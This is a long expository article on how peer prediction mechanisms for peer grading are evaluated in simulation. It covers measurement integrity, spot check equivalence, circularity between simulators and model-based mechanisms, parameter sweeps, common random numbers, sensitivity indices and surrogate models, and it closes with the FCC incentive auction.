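Payments usually can't be negative either, which can make effort far more expensive for the designer. In another of their examples, full effort costs an agent $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. To get full effort, the designer must pay $1 for the extra 0.1 points. That is $10 a point, or an average of $100 for full effort. Subtracting 9 from every score would bring the average payment down to $10, but an agent who scored 0 would then owe $90.

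### Comparing mechanisms by what effort costs

Zhang and colleagues used the payment condition to compare mechanisms. For each mechanism, they calculated the smallest total budget that would sustain a target effort, and they counted the cheapest as the best. They simulated 50 agents and 500 tasks, with 50 tasks per agent and five agents per task. They took the error rates from a dataset in which 18 people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis.

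The program sets the agents' effort in this simulation, and no agent searches for its best level. The program first sets every agent to the target effort and generates 10,000 samples of scores, then lowers one agent's effort and generates scores again. The difference gives an estimate of how fast the payment rises with effort. The "chosen" effort comes from putting this estimate into the first-order condition.

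Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of turning scores into money. A linear scheme pays a fixed rate per point, possibly plus a constant. A threshold scheme pays a bonus to anyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. They set the cut-off at the 75th percentile of simulated scores, so about a quarter of agents receive the bonus.

A rough calculation with their error rates shows why the choice matters. Under output agreement, two agents who both work on a task agree about 74% of the time, and they agree about 55% of the time if either one guesses. If everyone's effort is 0.5, one agent's agreement rate rises by about 0.092 per unit of extra effort. The marginal cost of effort at that level is 1, so the linear rate must be 1/0.092, or about 10.9. An agent who agrees with peers 60% of the time earns about 6.5 for effort that cost 0.25, and the total payment to 50 agents is about 327. Most of that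 money rewards agreement that guessing would have produced. With a threshold bonus, the total is about 30.

A threshold can undo a mechanism's guarantee of honesty. Most guarantees concern the average score, and an agent who cares only about clearing a threshold may prefer a strategy with a lower average and a wider spread. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for mechanisms in which, whatever the threshold, an honest agent is at least as likely to clear it as one using any other strategy.

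Their own proposal, enforced agreement, achieves this for tasks with two possible answers, provided that agents' signals are positively correlated. The mechanism fixes in advance how many of each answer an agent's reports should contain. If an agent gives one answer too often, the mechanism flips the surplus at random before applying output agreement, so the agent gains nothing by overusing the popular answer.

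Enforced agreement needed the smallest budget at the four effort levels that Zhang and colleagues tested, particularly when the fixed numbers matched how common each answer really was. More generally, mechanisms needed smaller budgets when their scores responded strongly to effort relative to the scores' random variation. The advantage of threshold bonuses over the best linear scheme grew as the target effort rose.

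The ranking of mechanisms at a given target does not depend much on using e² as the cost. Under either payment scheme, the required rate or bonus is proportional to the marginal cost at the target, so another cost function would raise or lower all the budgets together, as long as the payments still covered the agents' costs. The amounts do depend on the cost function, and a real designer does not know the agents' costs and cannot see their effort. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) addresses this with a mechanism that runs in rounds and uses the reports from earlier rounds to learn how much to pay.

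A budget that can sustain effort may still fail to produce it. In the calculation for output agreement, an agent gains from working only to the extent that others work too. The linear rate of 10.9 satisfies the condition at an effort level of 0.5, but also at 0.8, 0.1 and zero. If the other agents aren't trying, their reports are guesses, and an agent who reads carefully will match them no more often than one who doesn't.

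### Whether λ = 1 is twice the effort of λ = 0.5

A grader with λ = 1 has twice the λ of a grader with λ = 0.5, but how much more effort that represents depends on the measure. The first grader takes 2 draws on average and the second takes 1.5, so the first takes a third more. Compared with a single draw, the first grader's noise variance is lower by 0.77 and the second's by 0.45, a ratio of about 1.7. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the noise variance by 0.33, but raising it by the same amount again, to 1.5, lowers it by only 0.24.

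Burrell and Schoenebeck conclude that neither the ratios nor the differences between values of λ have a clear meaning. But all these measures agree that a higher λ tends to produce more accurate signals from graders with the same bias. To test whether payments reflect effort, they therefore compare the ranking of graders by payment with their ranking by λ. A finding that payments rose in proportion to λ would mean little, because a modeller could relabel every λ as its square, and payments in the same simulated class would no longer be proportional to the effort number.

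Adding a cost of effort doesn't determine the scale on which effort is measured. An agent with effort e and cost e² behaves exactly like an agent with effort f = e² and cost f, because each level of accuracy has the same cost in both descriptions. The mixture model comes closer to a natural unit. If e is the share of tasks an agent works on, then e = 0.5 means twice as many tasks as e = 0.25, though it doesn't specify how long each task takes.

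In some settings effort has real units. *Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (2018) considers campaigns in which participants contribute effort that they or the organiser can measure as time, data volume or sampling rate. The organiser wants the effort itself and defines profit as total effort minus the prize, so twice the effort is worth twice as much.

Course staff care about grading time only as a means to accurate grades. A student who knows the material may grade more accurately in ten minutes than one who doesn't would in half an hour, and a page can stay open while its reader is away. If every draw stood for one reading of equal length, λ = 1 would take a third more time than λ = 0.5. Justifying that conversion from draws to time would require measuring how real graders' errors shrink as they spend longer on the same essay.

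## Scoring a mechanism against truths hidden from it

A simulation of peer grading stores every true score and effort level, so the researcher can compare them with the rewards the mechanism computed from the reports alone. Staff in a real course could imitate this by regrading a sample of essays, but their grades would also be estimates and would not show how much care a student took in grading.

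### The definition of measurement integrity

Burrell turns the comparison into a single number, the measurement integrity of a mechanism M:

$$\mathrm{MI}_{P,Q,\mathrm{corr}}(M) = E_{P,M}\left[\mathrm{corr}(q,\, r^M)\right]$$

P is the data-generating process. One run of it produces a class, a set of essays with true scores, an assignment of graders to essays, and the reports. Q is a quality function that takes the finished run and gives each student a number for how good their reports were, and q is the list of those numbers. In the main experiments, quality is the negative squared distance between a student's reports and the true scores, so higher is better. r^M is the list of rewards from the mechanism, and corr is a correlation function that compares q with r^M and returns a value from −1 to 1. E is the average over everything random, including the mechanism's own choices, such as which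 essays Φ-divergence pairing uses for its penalty.

A correlation suits this purpose because mechanisms give rewards in different units. MSE rewards are never above 0, while the Peer Truth Serum can give 50 for one match, and the staff would convert either into course credit anyway. Conversions that don't matter for this use don't change the correlation.

A mechanism can't score above 1 in any term, so its average can be near 1 only if its rewards track quality in almost every term. Middling averages are harder to interpret, because a mechanism that scores 0.5 every term has the same measurement integrity as one that scores 0.9 in half the terms and 0.1 in the rest.

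### How the choice of correlation matters

If the staff want to give credit only to the better half of the graders, they need rewards that separate the two halves. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the rewards do this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen grader from the better half gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen grader from the other half, so random rewards would give an AUC of 0.5. Burrell rescales it to 2 × AUC − 1 so that it ranges from −1 to 1.

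If the staff want to rank the graders, Kendall's tau is more suitable. When there are no ties, it is the share of pairs of graders in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If they want credit to rise in proportion to accuracy, they need Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the relationship between rewards and accuracy is to a straight line.

The three measures can give very different results. An invented example has five graders, A to E, and three mechanisms. For the AUC, the better group is A and B, the two graders above the median.

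| Grader | Total squared error | "Jackpot" reward | "Two groups" reward | "Alarm" reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 40 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 50 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| E | 160 | 1 | 3 | −20 |
| **AUC** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| **Kendall's tau** | | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Pearson's correlation** | | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

Jackpot ranks everyone correctly, but its rewards make A look like the outlier when the outlier is E. Two groups puts A and B on top but gets the order wrong within each group. Alarm identifies E, whose errors are so large that they dominate Pearson's correlation, but ranks the other four backwards. Instructors could use Alarm to find the one student who needs retraining, but they should avoid it if they give credit by rank.

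### Simple consensus against published mechanisms

In their main experiment, Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students. For each assignment, every student handed in one submission and graded four. They simulated 50 semesters for each number of assignments from 1 to 15, and every student reported their signal honestly.

Alongside the published mechanisms, they tested versions that first fit a statistical model of graders, called PG1, to the reports. Model-based MSE compares each report with the model's estimate of the true score instead of with the plain average. Model-based pairing works like Φ-divergence pairing, but uses the model to calculate how often two reports should occur together instead of counting how often they did.

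Plain MSE and model-based MSE scored highly on all three correlations, and their Pearson correlations came close to 1 as the number of assignments grew. Most of the published mechanisms did worse than output agreement, Burrell and Schoenebeck's second simple baseline. The exceptions were the KL and H² versions of model-based pairing, which use different choices of the function Φ. Both mostly beat output agreement, but H² scored lower on Pearson's correlation because it occasionally gave a student an extremely negative payment.

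A little algebra shows why plain MSE does so well. Let ε be the error in one grader's report, including bias, and let m be the average error of the other three graders. The consensus contains a quarter of ε and three quarters of m, so the report differs from the consensus by ¾(ε − m). If the others' errors are independent and average zero, with variance v, the expected penalty is

$$\tfrac{9}{16}\,\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{3}{16}\,v$$

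The second term is the same for everyone on average, so the expected penalty rises linearly with the grader's true squared error. The effect of being paired with inaccurate partners by chance evens out over an academic term. A rough calculation with the model's settings, treating errors as normally distributed, gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.8 after one assignment and 0.96 after ten.

Output agreement discards information about the size of large errors. If an essay deserves a 7 and the peer is an unbiased passive grader, a report of 7 matches the peer's report 27% of the time and a report of 5 matches it 10% of the time. A report of 4 matches about 4% of the time and a report of 2 almost never, so these two reports earn nearly the same, although the squared error rises from 9 to 25.

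Under the Peer Truth Serum, a match on a rare score can earn more than ten times as much as a match on a common one, so a grader's total depends heavily on which essays they happened to receive.

The original form of Φ-divergence pairing has too little data. It splits each assignment's essays in half and uses one half to estimate how often each combination of scores occurs in the other. Each half has 250 essays with six pairs of graders per essay, so the method must estimate the frequencies of 121 combinations, many of them rare, from 1,500 pairs of reports.

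The most striking failure was Yuqing Kong's Determinant-based Mutual Information mechanism, which has some of the strongest guarantees in the field. Under its assumptions, honesty is an agent's best strategy whatever the other agents do. The mechanism splits the essays that two students both graded into two parts, tabulates their reports for each part in an 11-by-11 matrix, and multiplies the two determinants. A matrix of that size has a determinant of zero unless it contains at least eleven nonzero entries, but each student grades only four essays, so the mechanism would give every student a reward of zero. Burrell and Schoenebeck got it to work by reducing the scale to "below 7" and "7 or above" and having groups of four students grade the same essays, but it still did not perform particularly well.

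### Ranking graders by effort

A mechanism that tracks squared error well can still fail to measure effort, because squared error also includes bias. The squared bias has a variance of 2 across the simulated class, whereas differences in effort make the noise variance vary by only about 0.1. More than nine tenths of the real differences in accuracy therefore come from bias, which students in the model cannot reduce by trying harder.

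Squared error also depends on luck, because a student who picks a number at random may hit the true score. Burrell and Schoenebeck therefore repeated the test with effort as the measure of quality. In the repeated test, classes had 100 students and ten assignments, and the model-based mechanisms could now subtract their estimate of each grader's bias before scoring.

With only active and passive graders and no bias, simple baselines again did best. Adding bias hurt plain MSE much more than model-based MSE. The sliding scale of effort was harder for every mechanism. Model-based MSE, the best of them, had a median tau of about 0.3 over 500 simulated semesters. When there are no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is

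$$\frac{\tau + 1}{2} = \frac{0.3 + 1}{2} = 0.65$$

A class of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, so the mechanism ordered about 3,200 correctly, compared with 2,475 for random rewards. Burrell and Schoenebeck think few of the misordered pairs differed greatly in effort, because the same mechanism separated active from passive graders well. Burrell concludes that such rewards may encourage a student to be in the top half of the graders but would do little to encourage the tenth-best grader to become the ninth-best.

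Much of the shortfall comes from the small number of essays each student grades, so the mechanism may not be the main cause of the low figure. If the staff knew every true score and every bias, they could rank the graders by their remaining squared error. But over forty grades, chance makes that error vary at least as much as effort does. By a rough calculation, even this ranking would have a tau of only about 0.4, or 70% of pairs in the right order.

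Burrell and Schoenebeck also simulated the same students and essays repeatedly to see how much a ranking changes by chance. They call the variation negligible because almost every variance of tau was below 0.006, and a change of 0.006 in tau corresponds to only about 15 pairs. But variance is a squared quantity, so a variance of 0.006 means a standard deviation of about 0.077, which corresponds to around 190 pairs.

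### Expressing integrity in spot checks

A measurement integrity of 0.6 means little to someone deciding whether to use a mechanism. Xu and colleagues translate such numbers into the amount of expert checking that would do as well. In their benchmark, an expert checks a randomly chosen share X of the tasks, and each agent gets a point for every checked task they answered correctly. If f is any measure of performance, such as measurement integrity, the Spot Check Equivalence of a mechanism M is

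$$\mathrm{SCE}(M) = \sup\{X : f(M) \ge f(\text{spot-checking a share } X)\}$$

It is the largest share of tasks an expert could check without outperforming the mechanism. If checking half the tasks gave an integrity of 0.60 and checking 60% gave 0.66, a mechanism with an integrity of 0.63 would be equivalent to checking about 55%.

Xu and colleagues wanted a measure of fairness that would also indicate how much a mechanism costs to run. In their two-agent contest for a single prize, the correlation between score and quality is ρ = 1/√(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of the scoring error. The prize that sustains an effort of ξ is therefore

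$$W = \frac{4\xi\sqrt{\pi}}{\rho}$$

Halving the correlation doubles the prize.

They prove a more general link through *sensitivity*, which is the rate at which an agent's expected score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Zhang and colleagues use sensitivity to compare mechanisms, noting that a mechanism that pays everyone 1 gives nobody a reason to lie but has a sensitivity of zero. Suppose quality is normally distributed around effort with standard deviation σ_q, and the expected score rises by k for each unit of quality. If σ_s is the standard deviation of the score, the sensitivity is k/σ_s and the correlation between score and quality is kσ_q/σ_s, which is σ_q times the sensitivity. The proof also assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the number of agents tends to infinity.

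Their simulation, with 50 agents and 500 tasks, drops those assumptions. Over 5,000 runs at each setting, mechanisms with higher measurement integrity needed smaller payments to sustain the same effort, down to the minimum that covers the agents' costs. At an effort of 0.6, that minimum is 50 × 0.36 = 18, regardless of measurement integrity. Estimating integrity also took far fewer runs than estimating the payment.

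At that effort, output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum did better than an expert who checks 60% of the tasks. Mechanisms related to Φ-divergence pairing did about as well as an expert who checks a little under 50%, and they improved when each agent had more tasks. All the peer prediction mechanisms did poorly when everyone's effort was low, because an agent's score then depended on comparisons with noisy reports.

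The 60% figure probably makes peer prediction look better than it is. Xu and colleagues give unchecked tasks a score of zero and treat that choice as harmless. But random checking covers more of some agents' tasks than of others', so some agents get more points just because the expert checked more of their work. An agent at effort 0.6 is right about 55% of the time, so if each unchecked task earned 0.55 points instead of zero, this effect would almost disappear. By a rough calculation, checking about 40% of the tasks would then do as well as checking 60% does under the original rule.

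The Peer Truth Serum does well in this simulation but did poorly in the simulated course. The four answers here are almost equally common, so every match earns between about 3 and 5 and there are no jackpots. The mechanism is the same in both simulations, so its measurement integrity depends on the data-generating process.

### Truths that exist by stipulation

A sceptic can object that "effort" in a simulation is only a parameter that makes a random number more accurate, and that the name does not make it behave like a student's attention. The true score is also artificial, since no essay exists. On this view, such an experiment shows only that a mechanism recovers numbers the researcher put there.

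Whether peer prediction seems worth using can depend heavily on a modeling assumption. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* concludes that adding peer prediction to spot checks makes them worse. Xu and colleagues disagree, and attribute part of the difference to payment rules, which that paper holds fixed and adds up task by task. The rest comes from how agents who make no effort are modeled. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, these agents guess independently and rarely agree, whereas in the earlier paper they all receive the same worthless signal, so they agree perfectly and can earn the maximum. That assumption alone makes the Spot Check Equivalence of peer prediction zero.

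Either assumption could hold, since students who skim may guess separately or may all rely on the same easy cue. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) points out that peer prediction pays more for worse information if low-effort signals agree more often than high-effort ones. In Burrell and Schoenebeck's model, two unbiased active graders who read an essay that deserves a 7 give it the same score about 32% of the time. Students who only counted typing errors might agree 80% of the time and earn two and a half times as much under output agreement. The model contains no such students, and Burrell and Schoenebeck leave them to future work.

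Plain MSE's success also depends on the assumption that the graders' biases average zero, because a mechanism that compares students only with each other cannot detect an error they all share. Suppose the whole class is two points too generous, except for one student who grades every essay correctly. That student's reports are 2 below the other three and 1.5 below the consensus, for a penalty of 2.25 per essay. The generous graders are only 0.5 above the consensus, so their penalty is 0.25 each.

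Burrell answers the sceptic by relying mainly on failures, since a mechanism that cannot measure quality in a simplified model is unlikely to do so in a real course. This argument is persuasive where the model is easier than reality, and in most respects it is, because the simulated students are honest and make independent errors. But the model puts mechanisms that need many reports per student at a disadvantage, and the Peer Truth Serum recovered in a different simulation, which shows that a failure may not carry over either. Burrell's negative results are therefore most convincing for courses like the simulated one, where students grade a handful of essays on a scale with many scores.

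### Mechanisms that share the simulator's assumptions

The model-based mechanisms raise a different problem. PG1 comes from Piech and colleagues' work on Coursera grades, and Burrell and Schoenebeck built their simulated class along similar lines. The best peer prediction mechanisms may therefore have won because they used a model that closely matched the simulation.

| Feature | The simulated class | PG1, as the mechanisms use it |
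|---|---|---|
| True scores | Whole numbers from 0 to 10, with mean 7 and variance 2.1 | Normal distribution with mean 7 and variance 2.1 |
| Bias | A constant for each grader, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 | The same |
| Noise | Depends on the essay's score and on how many draws the grader takes | Normal, with the same variance for all of a grader's reports |
| Signals | Rounded, and never outside 0 to 10 | Any number |

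In PG1, a grader's reliability is 1 divided by the noise variance. The fitting procedure starts with a typical bias and reliability for every grader. It estimates each true score from a weighted average of the reports and the class mean of 7, uses those estimates to update each grader's bias and reliability, and repeats until the scores barely change. For example, if four unbiased graders of typical reliability report 8, 9, 9 and 10, the estimate is about 8.7 instead of their average of 9, because scores near 7 are more common.

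These estimates came closer to the true scores than the plain consensus did, with and without bias. But Burrell and Schoenebeck tested this on data from their own simulator, where the class mean of 7 and the distribution of biases match what the procedure assumes.

Model-based pairing had a further advantage, because one of its settings was tuned using the hidden truths. It performed best when Burrell and Schoenebeck stopped it from relying on its own reliability estimates, which is understandable when it has only four reports per student. They instead set every grader's reliability to 1/0.7, the value for an active grader, because this gave close to the best performance in simulation. In the main experiment, however, the noise variance for an essay that deserves a 7 averages about 1.4, twice the assumed 0.7. The setting therefore implies a correlation of 0.75 between two unbiased graders'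 signals, when the real figure is closer to 0.6. A designer who measured the graders accurately would not have arrived at 1/0.7. Finding it required trying several values and checking the results against the truths, which the staff of a real course cannot do.

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) list selective tuning of a favoured method as a questionable practice. To show the effect of such practices, they invented a prediction method with no expected advantage and registered a plan for testing it. In the planned test, it performed almost identically to the standard method it was based on. The new method looked superior after they changed the data-generating process, dropped that standard method from the comparison and reported only some of the conditions.

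Burrell and Schoenebeck did much better than that. They disclosed the tuning, kept the baselines that beat their own adaptations, and reported that several of their new mechanisms brought no significant improvement. Still, model-based pairing could be tuned for the comparison, while MSE and output agreement have no settings to tune.

Burrell and Schoenebeck reply to the charge of circularity that the generator and the estimator differ. They did not generate data from PG1, partly because real grades and most mechanisms use whole numbers, and partly to avoid giving the mechanisms "unrealistically accurate information". They add that a real designer would also choose a reasonable model from the literature and tune it on past data.

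The reply rules out the crudest form of circularity, in which a procedure recovers parameters from its own equations. But the two models differ mostly in the shape of the noise. Both rely on the assumptions that each grader has one constant bias, that errors are independent, and that errors centre on the truth once bias is removed. Real graders violate the first assumption. The Coursera students marked weak work up and strong work down, and PG1 would estimate no bias for a grader who did both equally. The comparison with past data is also of limited use, because a designer could not learn from past data that 1/0.7 works best.

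The circularity casts doubt only on the claim that adding a statistical model improves a mechanism. Plain MSE and output agreement use no statistical model, so their advantage over most published mechanisms cannot come from a resemblance between PG1 and the simulator. Burrell and Schoenebeck also ran the mechanisms on real grades, where nobody had designed the errors to suit PG1.

Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) see the same conflict throughout statistics, where people who propose a method usually also write the simulation that tests it. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, they propose separating the two jobs. Researchers would contribute data-generating processes to a shared collection, and anyone with a new method would have to test it on all of them. For peer grading, the collection could include classes with a shared bias, graders who favour the middle of the scale, and students who count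 typing errors. Good results across all of these would depend less on any one set of assumptions. But Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that simulations alone cannot show how closely any data-generating process resembles reality.

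## Varying parameters across a range

Researchers could use the shared collection that Bartoš and colleagues propose to test a mechanism under several models. A parameter sweep instead varies the settings within one model. The researcher picks a setting, such as the number of careful graders, and reruns the simulation at a range of values. If mechanism A measures effort better than mechanism B in one kind of class, a sweep can show whether B overtakes A in other classes, and roughly at which value. Course staff need to know this because they cannot tell how many of their own students are careful.

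### From 10 careful graders to 90

Burrell and Schoenebeck varied the number of active, or careful, graders in a class of 100 from 10 to 90, in steps of ten, with passive graders making up the rest. At each step, they simulated 100 semesters of ten assignments with honest reports and without bias, and measured how reliably each mechanism paid active graders more than passive ones. They then repeated all the simulations with bias.

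Among the versions of Φ-divergence pairing that count how often reports occur together, the one using total variation distance did best when there was no bias. Its advantage was clearest when most of the class was active.

Adding bias changed how the mechanisms ranked. Burrell's later charts of the same sweep appear to list twelve mechanisms from best to worst, which gives these approximate positions.

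| Mechanism | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based MSE | 1 | 1 |
| Plain MSE | 2 | 4 |
| Model-based pairing, H² version | 3 | 2 |
| Output agreement | 4 | 8 |
| Model-based pairing, KL version | 5 | 3 |
| Φ-divergence pairing, total variation version | 7 | 11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | 10 | 12 |

Like plain MSE, the best published mechanisms that use no statistical model cannot correct for bias, and they also lost heavily. Model-based pairing lost more than model-based MSE did. Its H² version still overtook plain MSE, but some of its other versions did not.

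Burrell and Schoenebeck ran their simulations with either no bias or a bias variance of 1, so their sweep shows that plain MSE drops in the ranking somewhere between the two, but not where. The unbiased runs also make the model-based mechanisms look better than they should. In those runs, they fixed every bias estimate at zero, which spared the mechanisms any errors from correcting for a bias that did not exist. Course staff would not know that they could skip the correction.

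Suppose a scorer knows that every essay's true score is 7, and each student grades four essays on each of ten assignments. The scorer can use each grader's average squared error directly, or first subtract the grader's average error on each assignment. Subtracting removes the bias, but it also removes some of the random error that distinguishes careless graders from careful ones. To estimate roughly how much this loss matters, we divide the gap between the average active and passive scores by the typical spread within a group, and compare the result for the two methods.

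Without bias, this ratio is 4.0 for the uncorrected scores and 3.5 for the corrected ones. Bias does not change the corrected ratio, but the uncorrected ratio falls to 3.5 when the biases have a standard deviation of about a third of a point, and to 0.9 when it is a full point. Under these assumptions, correction is worthwhile once the standard deviation exceeds about a third of a point. One could look for the same crossing point in the full simulation with a finer sweep.

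### How many runs each setting needs

Each simulated semester gives a slightly different result, so the researcher averages many of them. The average still has some random error, called Monte Carlo error. If single results have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 0.08, 100 semesters give a standard error of 0.008, and halving it takes 400 semesters. Monte Carlo error matters most near a crossing point, where two mechanisms differ so little that noise can easily reverse their ranking.

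Running both mechanisms on the same simulated classes usually reduces the noise in a comparison. The technique is known as common random numbers, and Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Common Random Numbers*, explain it with the formula for the variance of a difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

If the researcher simulates A and B independently, the covariance is zero. If both face the same easy and difficult classes, their results tend to rise and fall together, and the last term cancels much of the noise. In the following invented example with five classes, the numbers are correlations between payment and effort.

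| Class | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| **Variance** | 0.00445 | 0.00555 | 0.00010 |

The covariance is 0.00495, so the variance of the difference is 0.00445 + 0.00555 − 0.00990 = 0.0001. With separate classes for each mechanism it would be 0.01, a hundred times larger. The standard error of the average difference is about 0.0045 with shared classes and 0.045 with separate ones, so a difference of 0.03 is clear with shared classes but can't be distinguished from noise with separate ones. Results in real simulations rarely match this closely, and if the covariance were negative, sharing classes would make the comparison less precise.

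Sharing is easy when the students' reports do not depend on the mechanism, because the researcher can generate the reports once and run every mechanism on them. It is harder when the comparison changes how the students behave. Programmers usually reuse a seed, the number from which a computer generates its whole sequence of random numbers. But if a passive grader becomes active and takes three draws per essay instead of one, the extra draws use up numbers that would have gone to the next grader, so every later grader gets different random numbers in the two runs.

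*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that reusing a seed was enough for the simple systems where people often used common random numbers, but that matching the numbers between runs is difficult in general agent-based models. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) propose computing each random number from a label for the event that uses it. In a grading model, the label might be "student 17, essay 203, second draw". That draw then has the same value in both runs, whatever the other students do.

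### Choosing which settings to run

A full grid includes every combination of parameter values, so its size grows quickly as parameters are added. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 settings, which at 100 semesters per setting requires ten million simulated semesters.

Researchers therefore often cover only part of the space. *Galaxy Era* (Stichler, 2024) uses an agent-based model to compare ways of selling the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Stichler identifies seven design parameters, one of which, the pricing rule, has four options. Even if the other six had only two options each, there would be 256 possible designs. Stichler tested six designs and some individual parameters in just over 300 runs, and describes the evaluation as exploratory.

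The alternative to a grid that takes the least computation is to vary one parameter at a time, which needs about 50 settings instead of 100,000. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that plotting the output against each parameter can reveal curves and thresholds. But this design misses effects that appear only when two parameters change together. The numbers in the following invented example are mechanism A's advantage over mechanism B.

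| | Small biases | Large biases |
|---|---|---|
| Few careful graders | 0 | 0 |
| Many careful graders | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who starts with few careful graders and small biases, and changes one thing at a time, will conclude that neither matters.

Global designs vary all the parameters together. A Latin hypercube with 100 settings divides each parameter's range into 100 slices and uses every slice exactly once, combining the slices of different parameters at random. It covers each range finely without trying every combination.

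Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the parameters. The first-order index for a parameter is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the researcher fixed that parameter, as *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains. The total-effect index, which *SSRCA* (2025) applies to agent-based models, also counts the parameter's interactions with the others. For an output Y and a parameter X_i, they are

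$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where X_∼i stands for all the parameters except X_i. If the four cells in the example are equally likely, the advantage has a mean of 1 and a variance of 3. Its average is 0 with small biases and 2 with large ones, and those two averages have a variance of 1, so the first-order index of bias is 1/3. The total-effect index is 2/3, because bias makes no difference when there are few careful graders and creates a variance of 4 when there are many. The gap between the indices reveals the interaction that the one-at-a-time design missed.

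The analysis takes N(d + 2) model evaluations for d parameters, with N in the hundreds or thousands, according to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025). Five parameters with N = 1,000 need 7,000 evaluations, far fewer than the full grid but far more than 50. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes a less computationally intensive option that combines a Latin hypercube with rank correlations between parameters and output. It also reports that one faster variance-based method wrongly counted the random variation between runs as an effect of the parameters. Averaging several runs at each setting reduces that risk.

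The indices are most useful for comparing two mechanisms, A and B, when Y is the difference between their results. A parameter with a large index may still leave the ranking unchanged. For example, it may move A's advantage from 1 to 9 without ever putting B ahead, so the researcher still has to check the sign of the difference across the range.

### Peer grades against an instructor's

A researcher can also simulate a few settings, fit a simple formula (a surrogate model) to the results, and use the formula in place of further runs. Burrell built one while studying whether several peer grades are better than one instructor's grade.

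Each simulated assignment had 120 submissions, graded from 0 to 5. The settings came from earlier work on peer-grading data from a computer science course. Students made an effort on about 80% of their grades and otherwise mostly guessed near the class average, while instructors always made an effort. Burrell used the reported grades to estimate each submission's true score, then compared the estimates with the true scores. The measures included squared error and the log score, which also accounts for how confident each estimate was.

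The average result was worse with four peer grades per submission than with one instructor grade, but better with six or eight. The error variances set in the model may explain this. One student's grade has an expected error variance of about 2.25 when the student makes an effort, compared with 0.41 for an instructor's. Averaging four such student grades reduces the variance to 0.56 and averaging six reduces it to 0.38, so it takes six to get below the instructor's variance. This rough calculation ignores the guesses and the statistical model that Burrell used to combine the grades.

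Although peer grading had a better average, its lower quartile of results was worse than the instructor's, even with eight peer grades. Burrell also applied a much stricter test, first-order dominance, which requires peer grading to do at least as well as the instructor at every point of the distribution, from the worst-graded submission to the best. The probability of passing rarely exceeded one half, and did so only with eight grades.

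Burrell then tried several ways of improving peer grading, reusing the same random seeds so that each was tested on the same students and submissions. Ignoring the worst fifth of graders made the results worse, because even weak graders provided some information. Spreading good and bad graders evenly across submissions did not help much, even though the program used the graders' abilities, which no real course could observe. Having an instructor regrade the 20% of submissions with the most uncertain scores improved the results. The benefit came mainly from the extra information, since uncertainty did little to identify the submissions with inaccurate grades. On average, seven of the 24 regraded submissions were in the least accurately graded quarter, compared with the six expected from choosing at random.

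The best use of an instructor depended on whether the goal was to improve the average or the worst results. With 480 peer grades and 60 instructor grades for 120 submissions, the average was highest when every submission received four peer grades and the instructor also graded half the submissions. On the log score, the worst results were least bad when the instructor alone graded half the submissions and the other half received eight peer grades each. The choice affected the worst results much more than the average.

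The simulations above used one set of values for the students' effort and reliability. To cover other classes, Burrell simulated nine combinations of the two, with six peer grades per submission. The average probability of making an effort was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and average reliability, which is 1 divided by the noise variance, was 0.6, 1.0 or 1.4. Linear regressions used effort and reliability to predict the probability that peer grading would have the better average or pass a dominance test. They explained 75% to 92% of the variance in that probability, depending on the test and the measure of error. Reliability alone explained 48% to 78%.

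The formulas take almost no time to evaluate, whereas each new simulation requires a lengthy statistical estimation. The formulas are good evidence that reliability matters more than effort within these ranges, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular class would pass. The percentages describe how well the regressions fit Burrell's simulations, not how well they predict new ones. Burrell's charts show standard deviations of roughly 0.25 to 0.65 for the predicted probabilities, which is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1. A straight-line formula can also miss a sudden change between the simulated settings.

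### Rerunning an auction that happened once

A sweep can vary the rules of a mechanism as well as the participants. This is especially useful for a mechanism that has operated only once, such as the incentive auction that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held in 2016 and 2017. The FCC bought broadcasting rights from television stations for $10.05 billion and sold mobile internet licences in the cleared part of the spectrum for $19.8 billion. It bought the rights through a descending auction, in which it offered each station less and less money to give up its channel. A station that refused an offer stayed on the air. When a station could no longer fit into the remaining channels without interference, its price stopped falling.

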